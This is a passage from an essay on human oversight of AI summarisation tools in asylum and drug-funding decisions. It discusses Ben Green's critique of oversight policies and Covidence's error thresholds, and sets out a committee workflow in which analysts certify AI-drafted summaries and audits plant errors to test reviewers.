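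### Showing the summary to the person affected

The person a file is about is the only reader who knows the facts independently of the file. Under Britain's Access to Medical Reports Act 1988, when an employer or insurer asks a patient's doctor for a report, the patient can see it before it goes out and ask for corrections. If the doctor refuses to make them, the patient can attach a statement of disagreement.

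People find mistakes when they get the chance. In a survey of nearly 23,000 American patients who had read their doctors' notes, published by Sigall Bell and colleagues in 2020, 21% said they had found a mistake, and 42% of those thought it was serious. Some of the patients may have been wrong, but each report gave somebody a particular line to check.

An asylum office that asked applicants to check its summaries would have to translate them and allow perhaps ten working days for a reply, which would lengthen an already long wait. The check would help applicants with lawyers more than those without. Some applicants would try to improve their account as well as correct it, but the office can ask them to point to the relevant passage in the transcript. Applicants also can't correct details they don't know are relevant.

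### Ben Green's objection

In 2022 the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do this, and that the policies do harm by making unsound tools look safe and letting agencies and developers pass the blame to front-line staff.

Green would require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the case and approve or reject it. The Home Office's 2024 pilot would have struggled to meet the second requirement. Specialists removed the bad summaries before caseworkers saw them, so the pilot didn't test whether caseworkers would notice them.

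Covidence, which sells software for systematic reviews, uses a test that a tool can fail. Its *Beyond evaluation* explains that the company sets the required performance by asking how much damage an error would do and how much control the reviewer keeps. Covidence released a feature that suggests who sponsored a study, because mistakes there matter little and a person accepts or rejects each suggestion. It withheld a feature that excluded records automatically. That feature found 98.6% of eligible studies on average, above the required 98%, but only 65.7% in the worst review. However, the company was judging its own product, and Green would want outsiders to have a say.

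Green's objection is strong, but the existing process should pass the same test. An office that bans a summarising tool because its error rate is unproven still relies on caseworkers whose error rate nobody has measured. Justification can also turn into paperwork, and it no longer holds once the developer changes the model. It works best alongside the other safeguards, because planted errors and random samples produce the evidence Green asks for.

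### A workflow for a funding committee

Suppose that a funder's committee has to decide whether to pay for the relapse drug.

| Step | What the software does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the tool | Nothing | The funder's board, after publishing the test results and taking comments |
| Set the question and outcomes | Nothing | The committee, including its patient members |
| Search | Drafts the query | A librarian |
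| Screen | Screens every record separately from an analyst | A second analyst, wherever the two disagree |
| Extract the data | Fills in the form, with a link for each value | An analyst, who also reads each paper for missing results |
| Rate the certainty | Gives a rating after two people have recorded theirs | The two raters |
| Summarise | Drafts the text and looks up every reference | A named analyst, who certifies that each source exists and supports the claim |
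| Correct the summary | Nothing | The same analyst, after replies from the manufacturer and patient groups |
| Fund or refuse | Nothing | The committee, which votes and signs its own reasons |
| Audit | Nothing | A separate team, which reports to the board |

The committee lists the outcomes it needs, including side effects, before anyone runs the software, so it can see if the summary leaves one out. Two members also read the six trial papers before they see the summary, and each writes half a page on the benefits and harms, which might take an afternoon. If weight gain is in their notes but not in the summary, the committee finds out before it votes. With a hundred trials, they could read the five largest and five more chosen at random.

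The manufacturer will look for missing benefits and the patient groups for missing harms, so the analyst should hear from both. If she rejects a correction, it goes to the committee alongside the summary.

Patients on the committee need some protection from fluent AI-written text. In the skin study that Columbia DBMI describes, wrong AI answers with explanations reduced laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. The committee therefore receives only text the analyst has certified, and the chair asks the patients for their view of the trade-off before the specialists speak.

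The software never recommends funding or refusing the drug. It can calculate that the drug would cost a net £16 million a year, but the committee has to decide what else the funder should give up to pay for it. The committee has to explain that decision in its signed reasons, clearly enough that a patient who is refused the drug could challenge it.

Every six months, the audit team plants errors in copies of old summaries to test whether analysts catch them, and checks a random sample of recent summaries against their sources. The board sets the lowest acceptable detection rate in advance. If the analysts fall below it, they go back to writing the summaries themselves until the board approves a new arrangement.
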